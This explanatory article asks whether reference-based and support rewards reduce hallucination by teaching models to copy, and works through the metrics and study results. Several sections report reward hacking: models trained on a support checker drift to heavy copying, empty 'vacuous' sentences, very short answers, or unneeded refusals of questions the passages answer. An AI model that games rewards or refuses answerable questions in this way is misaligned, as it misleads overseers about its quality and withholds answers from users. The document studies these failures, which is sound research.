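# Do reference-based rewards reduce hallucination by teaching models to copy?

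## What a reference is, and how copying is measured

A language model can write false or unsupported statements, called hallucinations, as fluently as true ones. One common remedy is further training with a reward. A program scores each of the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reference-based training, the score comes from comparing the answer with a reference, which is a text that people trust, such as the document behind a summary.

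Models trained this way often make fewer unsupported statements. But Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) observed in *Faithful or Extractive?* that a summary can become more faithful simply by copying more of the document, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at paraphrasing. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from copying and whether copying is a fault.

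### Source texts and reference answers

The word "reference" has two meanings in this literature, and the argument goes astray quickly if they run together.

A source text is the document that the model receives with the request and should summarize or use to answer. Sometimes a search system fetches the passages, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A reference answer is an example output that a person or another model wrote in advance. Only the scoring program has access to it while the model being trained is answering.

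A support reward increases with the share of an answer's statements that a second model, the support checker, classifies as supported by the source text. An overlap reward increases as the answer shares more words and phrases with the reference answer.

A model can copy sentences word for word from the source text because the source is in its input. It never sees the reference answers, so over many rounds of training it can only move towards the kind of wording they tend to have. An overlap reward therefore leads the model to copy from the source only if the reference answers themselves took their wording from the source. Where their writers paraphrased, an output that copies the source loses points.

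Often the prompt contains no source text to copy, as in a request to write something from scratch. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used an overlap reward to train models to follow general instructions, mostly writing tasks. People wrote a little under half of the reference answers, and language models wrote the rest.

Summarization offers the clearest evidence that how much a model copies depends on its reference answers. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, studied summarization systems on two collections of news articles. The reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail are bullet-point highlights that borrow a good deal from the article, while those in XSum are the opening sentences of BBC stories and mostly use fresh wording. One system, a network with a built-in mechanism for copying source words, was trained separately on each collection. After training on CNN/Daily Mail,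 about 35% of its sentences were exact copies of a source sentence and another 34% were unbroken pieces of one. After training on XSum, it produced neither kind of sentence, and 91% of its three-word sequences appeared nowhere in the article, compared with 7% after training on CNN/Daily Mail.

Two cautions apply. First, most systems of that period learned by imitating the reference summaries, so the comparison concerns the influence of reference answers in general and only indirectly that of a reward. Second, a model can copy heavily even when its references copy only moderately. In the CNN/Daily Mail references, 71% of three-word sequences were new, but in the outputs of the systems trained on them, the figure was never above about 23%.

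### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as a span of words in a summary that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document don't count. When the model has no source text, "hallucination" means a false statement.

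A sentence is faithful if it agrees with the source text, and factual if it agrees with the world. Usually the two go together, but a sentence can be one without the other. Suppose a guidebook misprints the height of Everest as 8,489 metres instead of 8,849. A model that repeats the guidebook's figure is faithful but wrong. Maynez and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, but didn't give the year of the election. One system's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, though nothing in the article supported that date.

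Researchers sometimes build the first kind of case on purpose. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on "counterfactual" passages, which conflict with what a model has learned elsewhere, to see whether it would follow the passage anyway.

Researchers disagree on whether a true but unsupported detail is a defect. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they make a better summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that what it calls "factual hallucinations" could improve summaries. When human annotators checked older systems' single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, they found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of the hallucinations were additions from outside the article, and over 90% of those additions were wrong. The models that had first trained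 on large amounts of general text were best at adding true details, so unsupported details are probably false less often in today's much larger models.

A support reward measures only faithfulness. It would give full credit for the wrong height of Everest if the source were the guidebook, and no credit for "2016" if the source were the BBC article. An overlap reward measures similarity to the reference answer, so it tracks faithfulness and factuality only indirectly. The result can be only as faithful or factual as the reference answer, which in some datasets contains errors.

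### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it writes different answers when run several times on the same prompt. In training with a reward, a program collects several of these answers and scores each one. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. The program repeats this process over many prompts.

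Training gives the model no information about why an answer scored well. If high-scoring answers share a feature, training reinforces it, whether that feature is making only claims the passages support or quoting the passages at length.

Much recent work uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

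Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) explains that a positive advantage means the response scored above its group's mean, and training makes it more likely; a negative advantage means the reverse. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it is in a good sentence or a bad one. Older methods kept a separate network to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO is attractive partly because it uses the group's average instead, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes saves the memory such a network would take.

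Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains a model on a fixed collection of answer pairs instead of sampling answers during training. One answer in each pair is marked as preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In the original method people chose the preferred answer, but any score can be used to choose it, including a support reward.

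Both methods usually include a brake called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In symbols, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the brake. GRPO commonly carries this term as an explicit part of its objective; DPO has it built into its formula. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. A learned reward is accurate only for text like the text it was fitted to, and without a brake the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that some recent projects leave the penalty out. Note that it limits movement of every kind. Copying has no special place in the formula. (Papers often call the starting model the "reference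 model", a third use of the word that has nothing to do with either a source text or a reference answer.)

### Formulas for overlap, support and copying

The standard overlap scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, is in its basic form a measure of recall:

ROUGE-n recall = n-grams of the reference answer that the output also contains ÷ all n-grams in the reference answer

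Repeated n-grams count only as often as they occur in both texts.

BLEU comes from machine translation and works from the other side. It starts with precision, the share of the output's n-grams that occur in a reference. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, saw two ways in which plain precision goes wrong. An output consisting of "the" seven times has perfect one-word precision against "The cat is on the mat", so they clip the count: the reference has "the" twice, and the score drops from 7/7 to 2/7. And a two-word output such as "of the" can match perfectly while leaving out nearly everything. Hence a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the output's length c and the reference's length r:

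BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ ln p₁ + … + w_N ln p_N)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here pₙ is the clipped precision for n-grams of length n, and the weights w sum to one. The usual choice is N = 4 with equal weights, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of four precisions. If any of the four is zero, the whole score is zero. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for large test sets, where this rarely matters. It matters a great deal for one short answer, and Chang and colleagues smooth the counts when they use BLEU as a reward. Even good text rarely scores high, because there are many correct ways to say the same thing. A human translator in the original experiments scored only 0.35 against four references.

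The source text appears in neither formula.

It does appear in the support reward. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write it as

support reward = sentences whose support probability is at least κ ÷ all sentences in the answer

where the checker supplies the probability and κ is a fixed threshold. The formula does not ask how a sentence came by its support.

To measure copying itself, most researchers use two quantities from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million news articles with their summaries. A program goes through the output from left to right. At each position it looks for the longest run of words that also occurs, in the same order and without gaps, in the source. It marks that run as a fragment and continues after it; if the source lacks even the next word, it counts that word as new and moves on one place. A fragment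 may be a single word. Then

coverage = sum of fragment lengths ÷ number of words in the output

density = sum of squared fragment lengths ÷ number of words in the output

In their example, a ten-word summary contains one copied fragment of three words and one of four. Coverage is (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7 and density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. Squaring the fragment lengths distinguishes copied phrases from scattered shared words. Seven separate one-word matches would also give a coverage of 0.7, but a density of only 0.7. An output copied in one piece has a density equal to its own length, so density has no fixed maximum and is awkward for comparing long answers with short ones.

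Pham and colleagues use a stricter version of coverage, which they call the copy share. It includes only words inside verbatim matches of some minimum length, so shared words like "the" and "bridge" do not count as copying on their own.

None of these metrics measures faithfulness. Durmus and colleagues give the example of an article about the death of the world's oldest person, a few weeks after her 117th birthday, which mentions that she was born on March 5, 1898. A system summarized it as "The world 's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." Every word comes from the source, in one fragment of six words and one of four, counting "world's" as one word, so coverage is 1.0 and density is 5.2. But the date of death is wrong by 117 years.

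### One source text and three outputs

An invented case small enough to check by hand shows how the scores pull apart. The source text has three sentences:

> The council closed the old bridge on Monday because engineers had found cracks in two supports. The bridge will reopen in spring.

Someone has written a reference answer in fresh wording: "Two supports cracked, so the bridge is shut until spring." Someone else has written one by trimming and splicing the source: "The council closed the old bridge because engineers found cracks." Each has ten words. The model produces three outputs of eight words each:

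- Copied: "The council closed the old bridge on Monday."
- Reworded: "Damage will keep the bridge shut until spring."
- Invented: "Flooding will keep the bridge shut until spring."

The copied output is a single fragment of eight words, so its coverage is 8/8 = 1 and its density is 64/8 = 8. The reworded output shares the fragments "will", "the bridge" and "spring" with the source. These have one, two and one words, so its coverage is 4/8 = 0.5 and its density is (1 + 4 + 1)/8 = 0.75. Swapping "damage" for "flooding" doesn't change either score, because the source contains neither word.

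One-word ROUGE recall is enough to measure overlap here. The reworded reference shares 2 of its 10 words with the copied output ("the" and "bridge") and 5 with each of the other outputs ("the", "bridge", "shut", "until" and "spring"). The last column of the table assumes a checker that makes no mistakes.

| Output | Coverage | Density | Overlap with reworded reference | Overlap with spliced reference | Support reward |
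|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Reworded | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Invented | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

BLEU ranks the outputs the same way. If it counts only one-word and two-word n-grams, the reworded output has precisions of 5/8 and 3/7 against the reworded reference and a brevity penalty of e^(1 − 10/8), about 0.78. Its score is 0.40, the same as the invented output's. The copied output scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with that reference. Against the spliced reference, the copied output scores 0.57 and the other two score 0.

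Now treat the three outputs as one GRPO group. The advantages, which decide what training does next, come out as follows.

| Reward | Copied | Reworded | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with reworded reference | −1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Overlap with spliced reference | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Support | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |

With the reworded reference, training pushes the model away from copying and makes the invented flood more likely by exactly as much as the true account. A longer reference, or several references, might well contain the word "damage" and break that tie, but the score would still be computed without the source. With the spliced reference, the same formula pushes the model towards copying and penalizes the faithful rewording as much as the invention.

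Of the three rewards, only the support reward catches the flood. It also gives the copied sentence and the faithful rewording the same credit, so with a perfect checker it would not favour copying. But real checkers reject sentences in a model's own words more often than copied ones, and Pham and colleagues found that training on such a reward increased copying.

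## The view that these rewards pay for copying

Copied sentences pass a support checker more often than reworded ones, so rewarding supported sentences also rewards copying. Some researchers conclude that much of the measured drop in hallucination comes from models writing less in their own words, and that what they do write in their own words may be no more accurate than before.

### Summarizers that learned to quote

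The effect appeared early and by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried to train summarizers on human judgement instead of a formula such as ROUGE. They started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, and had it summarize Reddit posts and CNN/Daily Mail articles. Paid labelers read each text alongside four summaries and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned from 60,000 labels to predict those choices, and its predictions became the reward. Training also included a KL penalty.

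This reward was based on human labelers' judgments, not on overlap or an automatic check for support. The labelers could still see the source text, and their instructions, which did not mention copying, described a summary as bad if it "includes information that doesn't appear in the text".

The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, although its network had no built-in copying mechanism. It did choose what to copy. On news, 78% of its summaries began with the article's first three words, but only 1% did so when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". (GPT-2 skipped such openings before the training too, so the reward may not deserve the credit.)

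Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each collection by hand and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news. For a supervised model, trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. It paraphrased more but often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made them false. A third model was trained first to imitate human summaries and then on the reward. It copied far less, 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, and only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate.

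The labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. An even simpler program, which copies the first three sentences of the text, beat that model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of articles.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 already copied now and then, those summaries were true, the labelers chose them, and training made copying more common. The second is that the labelers could work quickly by checking little beyond whether a summary was copied. The researchers added this explanation because the first does not explain why people preferred three copied sentences to a human-written summary. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler agreed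 less than half the time.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up by an overlapping team, which gave labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons. On Reddit posts, these better-trained labelers gave low ratings to simple copying methods, which supports the second explanation. On news articles, they still preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries. The researchers mostly agreed when they checked those cases themselves, so the CNN/Daily Mail highlights may just be weak summaries.

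This time, training on the reward did not lead to mass copying. On a measure based on shared two-word sequences, the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, fell from 48.9% after supervised training to 46.0% after training on the reward, while the smaller one rose from 49.0% to 53.3%. The labels were better, but the models were also larger and had all been trained to imitate human summaries first. Still, a reward based on human preferences can evidently avoid mass copying if the people giving those preferences judge more than accuracy.

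An automatic reward may leave those other qualities out. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes a question-answering model trained on three rewards, for relevance, for facts that the passages support, and for completeness. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the model's answers became 76% longer and copied a great deal from the passages. Its completeness score rose sharply, but a smaller share of its sentences passed the factuality scorer (77%, against 83% with all three rewards). In that experiment, copying mainly earned reward by making answers seem complete. The result doesn't show what a support reward does by itself, because the model was also rewarded for completeness.

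### Why a support reward rises with copying

Pham and colleagues did that, and they began with some arithmetic. They call a sentence copied if at least half its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages, and authored otherwise. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of the authored ones. The number of accepted sentences is n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a. Dividing by n, and writing ρ for the share of sentences that are copied (n_c ÷ n), gives the support reward:

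R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

This is true of any answer, whatever the values. The incentive to copy depends on the bracket, which is positive if the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones. In that case, R rises linearly as the model copies more.

An invented example shows how much this can hide. A model produces ten answers of ten sentences each, copying 20 of the 100 sentences and writing the other 80 itself. The checker accepts 95% of the copied sentences and 75% of the rest, which gives 19 + 60 = 79 accepted sentences and an average reward of 0.79. The table shows three ways training could change the model, with s_c fixed at 0.95.

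| Model | Share copied (ρ) | Authored sentences accepted (s_a) | Reward (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Copies more | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Copies more, writes worse | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Writes better | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The second and fourth models earn the same reward, although one has cut the error rate of its own sentences from 25% to 10% and the other has not improved its own sentences at all. The third model has become worse at writing supported sentences but still scores well above its starting score. The reward can't be used to tell these cases apart, and neither can a hallucination rate computed in the same way.

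Results from Pham and colleagues suggest that the bracket is positive in practice. They sampled eight answers per question from four models on four collections of questions. In every combination of model and collection, the reward's checker rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones. Among answers to the same question, those that copied more tended to receive higher rewards. Picking the highest-scoring of the eight answers, without any training, increased copying for every model and every collection.

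Part of this gap comes from the checkers. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five of them, including Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which Pham and colleagues use in their reward. In summarization and long-form question answering, when unsupported claims shared the most word pairs with the source, the checkers caught only about half of them. The checkers also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased heavily. Missing the unsupported claims raises s_c and rejecting the supported ones lowers s_a, so both mistakes widen the gap.

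But the gap would remain with better checkers. In RAGTruth, a collection of model responses, people marked the unsupported passages by hand. Among 131,087 of its sentences, Pham and colleagues found errors in 12.2% of the authored ones and 1.9% of the copied ones. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences that copied least to 0.6% in the tenth that copied most.

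Even a perfect checker would, on average, reward copying more than rewording, because models sometimes reword a source inaccurately. This incentive would disappear completely only if a model's own sentences were as reliable as quotations.

These figures do not prove that rewording causes the errors. A model may write its own sentences mostly where the passages contain nothing worth quoting, and it would probably make errors there anyway. The widest gap in the samples fits this explanation, since it came from ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that retrieved documents often fail to answer. The cause does not change the training incentive, because the reward depends only on which sentences pass.

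### What a model learned from the reward

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, to maximize the support reward with GRPO and no KL penalty. The training questions came from RAGTruth and from ASQA, a set of factual questions that need paragraph-length answers. Each prompt included retrieved passages and an instruction to answer "in your own words".

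On ASQA's test questions, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, meaning that unsupported sentences fell from about 13% to about 1%. Meanwhile, the copy share rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Exact match, which measures how many of the known short answers appear in the model's response, fell from 45.5 to 27.6, so the model had become much less likely to give the facts that the question asked for.

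The shrinking came first, within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by about halfway. By the end, 81% of answers contained no authored sentences, up from 15%. The few authored sentences that remained were more reliable. A separate checker that was not used in training accepted 96% of them, up from 83%. With so few left, it's hard to say whether the model learned to write more carefully or stopped writing the risky sentences.

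The same training had a different effect on Llama-3.1-8B, whose copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. The model settled on sentences like "A film was made." and "A song was released.", and scored 99.8 on reward but 0.5 on exact match. Pham and colleagues call such sentences vacuous, meaning that the checker accepts them even when it is given the question without any passages.

This second result complicates the claim that support rewards teach copying. The rewards favour any sentence that the checker is unlikely to reject, including copied sentences and empty ones. Which kind a model learns to produce seems to depend on the model, though one run per model is thin evidence.

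### Three defences that moved the problem

To discourage copying, Pham and colleagues tried a KL penalty, a penalty on copying, and DPO in place of GRPO. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. Every figure except the word count is on a scale of 0 to 100. The vacuous share is the percentage of the model's supported authored sentences that are vacuous.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous share |
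|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 74 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 14 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 37 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 56 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 60 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

**The KL penalty.** This held copying at its original level. But answers became shorter and emptier, and the model declined to answer more than twice as often. The mathematics suggests why a stronger penalty wouldn't help. If training could reach its ideal solution, the probability of each answer would be proportional to

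(probability under the starting model) × e^(R/β)

If the starting model is equally likely to write two answers, one with a reward of 1.0 and the other with 0.8, the ideal solution at β = 0.04, the setting in these runs, makes the first e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the second. Raising β to 0.4 cuts the ratio to about 1.6. Real training stops well short of the ideal, but a larger β still weakens every effect of the reward, whether an answer scores well through careful writing or through a shortcut.

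A KL penalty worked better in another study. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) combined one with a support reward. The share of summaries that human raters found fully supported rose from 27.3% to 56.6%, while coverage rose only from 68.9% to 75.0%.

With the copy penalty, the reward was R minus a constant times the copy share. Pham and colleagues set the constant to the measured gap between s_c and s_a, 0.071 for this model, so that a copied sentence would get no more reward than an authored one. Copying fell sharply, but the model then declined 64.5% of the questions, mostly by writing that the passages didn't contain the answer. The reward stayed at 92, which was possible only if the checker classified most of these refusals as supported statements.

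Declining is correct when the passages lack the answer, but across all the models trained with the copy penalty, 47% of refusals were on questions that the passages answered at least in part. For example, a smaller Qwen model, asked about the tax on lottery winnings in California, replied that the passages did not give the rate, although a passage stated that California does not tax winnings from its own lottery.

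When DPO used pairs ranked by the support reward, the copy share rose to 53.4%. The researchers then tried pairs whose two answers had copy shares within two percentage points of each other. The copy share still rose, to 44.9%, probably because checkers accept sentences closer to the source more often, even when those sentences don't count as copied. Among authored sentences, the reward's checker accepted 91% of the third that most resembled a sentence in the passages and 75% of the third that resembled one least. The version trained on matched pairs did the least damage of the five, but it also gained the least reward.

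In a wider test on four models and five collections of questions, the KL and copy penalties led to a shortcut in about nine out of ten cases. The test used a strict rule, which counted a shortcut if copying, vacuous sentences or refusals rose by more than three percentage points, or if length fell by more than 15%. When Pham and colleagues raised the margin from three points to ten, the number of flagged results across these two methods and a third fell from 55 to 29 out of 60. Many of the shortcuts were therefore small, and the collapses in the table are the extreme cases.

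### Why one score per answer makes it worse

GRPO gives each answer a single advantage, so training makes all the sentences in an answer more likely or all of them less likely. Pham and colleagues illustrate this with a group of two answers. The first has three supported sentences, one of them copied. The second has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence. Their rewards are 1 and 2/3, with a mean of 5/6 and a standard deviation of 1/6, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore makes the copied sentence more likely and both supported sentences in the second answer less likely. If the model had left out the unsupported sentence, the second answer would also have scored 1, so the model can also raise its reward by writing less.

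They measured how often this happens in the sampled answers. The table leaves out sentences with an advantage of zero, which come from answers that scored exactly their group's average. "Grounded" means authored, supported and not vacuous.

| Kind of sentence | Share that GRPO makes more likely |
|---|---|
| Copied | 72.0% |
| Grounded | 75.5% |
| Vacuous | 58.8% |
| Authored and unsupported | 20.7% |

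Grounded sentences do slightly better than copied ones, but a model probably still drifts towards copying because some of its attempts at grounded sentences come out unsupported. Pooling the counts for grounded and unsupported sentences gives a success rate of about 61% for all such attempts, against 72% for copying.

Scoring each sentence separately does not by itself prevent the increase in copying. When Pham and colleagues rewarded each supported sentence separately, whether or not it was copied, all four models still copied more than before training. They propose withholding the reward from copied and vacuous sentences.

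### How far the evidence reaches

All of these models are small by current standards, with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes when it writes in its own words, which would shrink the bracket in the formula. The study shows some sign of this, since the gap between copied and authored sentences on ASQA was 18.5 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, and 11.1 for Qwen3.5-9B. But a smaller gap doesn't guarantee a weaker pull toward copying. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so a tiny difference between two answers can produce advantages as large as a big difference would. Better models would produce more ties, which have no effect, but when answers did differ, the pull could be just as strong. Finding out would require runs on larger models.

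The training data is also narrow, coming from two collections of question answering over retrieved passages. Each failed defence was tested in a single run per model. The most dramatic result, the jump in copy share to 72.8%, comes from training without a KL penalty, though many projects would use one. With the penalty, the two Qwen models copied no more than before on average, while the two Llama models copied somewhat more.

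The largest gap in the case for this view is that neither Pham and colleagues nor Ziegler and colleagues used a reference answer. The first group rewarded agreement with the source text, and the second rewarded the choices of people reading it. The formula for R does not cover overlap rewards, so the claim that they encourage copying needs separate evidence.

The arithmetic also does not establish that copying is a fault. Pham and colleagues themselves note that an ordinary support reward already produces verbatim quotation where an application calls for it.

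## The view that copying is the right behaviour

Some researchers would count it as a success if a reward taught a model to quote its sources. Long and colleagues deliberately train models to copy. They argue that a model answering from retrieved passages should repeat the relevant sentences rather than paraphrase them, especially in medicine, where patients and even doctors may not know enough to notice a mistake.

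### The case for quotation

A model that rewords a sentence can change a number, drop a condition or mix in information from elsewhere. Copying avoids rewording, and in RAGTruth copied sentences contained far fewer errors than those the models wrote in their own words.

A reader can also verify a quotation by searching for it in the source. Many systems offer citations instead, but Long and colleagues object that a cited passage doesn't always support the sentence attached to it. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the model answers in its own words and cites the exact phrases that support them. This makes checking quicker, but the reader still has to judge whether the phrases and the answer mean the same thing.

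In some fields the exact wording matters. If a contract gives a tenant "30 days from receipt" to object, "about a month" is a reasonable paraphrase, but a tenant who relies on it could miss the deadline.

Long and colleagues first compared six models' answers to 839 RAGTruth questions and found that models with higher coverage and density tended to have fewer unsupported words. But the models differ in many ways besides copying, and a better model might both quote more and make fewer mistakes. They therefore ran two experiments, the first using only prompts and the second using training.

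### Three ways to produce a copied answer

The prompting experiment compared three methods, which allow the model progressively more freedom.

- **Reordered sentences.** The model picks out every relevant sentence, word for word, and then chooses an order for them. It writes nothing itself.
- **Linked sentences.** The model does the same, but may add transitions of up to 15 words between the copied sentences.
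- **Iterative refinement.** One model writes an answer, and a second suggests how to make it more faithful, more relevant and more heavily copied. They repeat this for up to five rounds, or until the answer reaches a copying score of 0.99.

The copying score combines the two measures from *Newsroom*:

copying score = 0.6 × coverage + the smaller of (density^0.25 ÷ 4) and 0.4

The density term reaches its limit of 0.4 at a density of about 6.6. An answer therefore can't score 0.99 unless at least 98% of its words are in copied fragments, so even the loosest method aims for almost complete copying.

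Long and colleagues tried the methods on four models and three collections of questions. Two support checkers gave the reordered answers average scores between 88 and 92 out of 100, compared with 71 to 78 for answers from a model told simply to rely on the passage. Some of that gap may come from the checkers, which tend to give copied wording higher scores.

Strict extraction often made the answers read badly. The table shows the perplexity of answers to the RAGTruth questions. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for GPT-2 to predict, and lower figures suggest more fluent writing.

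| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to rely on the passage | 19.5 | 26.2 | 19.7 | 27.5 |
| Reordered sentences | 65.6 | 26.4 | 30.6 | 59.1 |
| Linked sentences | 73.3 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 34.2 |
| Iterative refinement | 18.5 | 17.8 | 20.1 | 22.6 |

Reordering more than doubled perplexity for two of the models and made almost no difference for Llama. Refinement avoided nearly all of this increase while keeping average support scores between 87 and 91. Perplexity is a crude measure of style, but these results suggest that heavy copying doesn't have to be clumsy if the model can smooth the transitions between copied passages.

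### Training a model to trust the passage

In the second experiment, Long and colleagues generated six candidate answers to each of 365 questions, three by the copying methods and three by ordinary prompts. They filtered out candidates that scored poorly on support, copying, relevance or fluency, then had another language model compare the rest in pairs to find the one with the fewest hallucinations. Finally, they used DPO to train the model to prefer that answer to the others.

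Most of the questions came with a known answer. For these, the researchers added the correct answer to the end of the winner and wrong answers to the losing copied candidates, a step they call "stamping".

FaithEval is a benchmark that contains deliberately false passages, and a model scores a point when it gives the answer that the passage supports. The version of CopyPasteLLM based on Llama-3-8B scored 92.8% on this benchmark, while the best competing method, Context-DPO, scored 80.2% after training on 18,000 samples.

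That is a large gain from very little data, but the comparison was uneven. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval itself. The researchers left those out of the test, but CopyPasteLLM had still trained on the same kind of passage. Context-DPO had trained on ConFiQA, a different benchmark with altered facts, and scored higher there. With Llama-3-8B, it scored between 88% and 92% on ConFiQA's three parts, compared with 81% to 87% for CopyPasteLLM. CopyPasteLLM did beat every method that had not trained on ConFiQA, so some of what it learned carried over.

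Scores on these benchmarks also depend heavily on the test setup. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports only 37.5% on FaithEval for a Llama-3 model of the same size trained with Context-DPO.

A bigger problem for the case for quotation is that the 92.8% comes from a multiple-choice test in which the model was told to reply with a single letter, so it doesn't measure quoting. When the models wrote out their reasoning, 37.2% of CopyPasteLLM's responses contained the expected answer, compared with 36.7% for Context-DPO. Both figures are probably too low, because FaithEval's answers are long and the match had to be exact, but they give little sign that CopyPasteLLM has an advantage in written answers.

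Two further runs, using Llama-3.1-8B and tested on ConFiQA, help separate the effect of the copied candidates from that of the stamped final answers. In the first, the researchers built the training pairs without any copied candidates. The resulting model did consistently worse than CopyPasteLLM, which is their best evidence that copied examples teach something other faithful answers don't. In the second, they kept the copied candidates but left out the stamping, and accuracy often fell almost to that of the untrained model, so much of the gain evidently came from the final answers. The first run doesn't isolate copying completely, because the recipe attaches wrong answers only to copied candidates, and removing those candidates may have removed part of the signal from the final answers too.

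Long and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that training barely changed how they represented information from the passage but did change how they represented information from memory. The researchers infer that the models learned to place less confidence in their memory. If that is right, copying served mainly to teach the models to trust the passage.

Copying may not be the only way to make a model follow its source. Si and colleagues used GRPO to train models on 10,000 invented questions, some of them with false passages, and rewarded correct answers without rewarding copying as such. Their version of Llama-3-8B rose from 52.0% to 74.6% on FaithEval. Long and colleagues found that its answers had a median coverage of 0.55, the same as an untrained model told to rely on the passage, compared with 0.84 for CopyPasteLLM. CopyPasteLLM also scored higher on FaithEval when Long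 and colleagues tested the two trained models side by side, but evidently a model can learn to follow its source more closely without quoting it more.

### How true sentences mislead

The case for quotation assumes that copied text is faithful. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, tested this on 1,600 summaries made entirely of text taken from news articles. One article was about an Indian army team that planned to collect rubbish on Mount Everest. It mentioned that more than 200 climbers had died trying to reach the top and, in the next sentence, that earlier groups had also tried to clean the mountain. A summarizer that could extract parts of sentences produced these two lines in a row:

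> More than 200 climbers have died
> to clean up the trash

Every word is in the article, but the summary gives the climbers a different cause of death.

Another summary was misleading even though it copied whole sentences. The article first said that most climbers fail to reach the summit, then described the rubbish they leave behind, then began a sentence about the army team with "That's why". The summary left out the part about the rubbish, so the team seemed to be going because most climbers fail.

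Human annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. Some summaries had more than one.

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "he" or "that" points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Such a word points to nothing, or could point to several things | 15.4% |
| Two pieces of text combine into a false connection | 1.1% |
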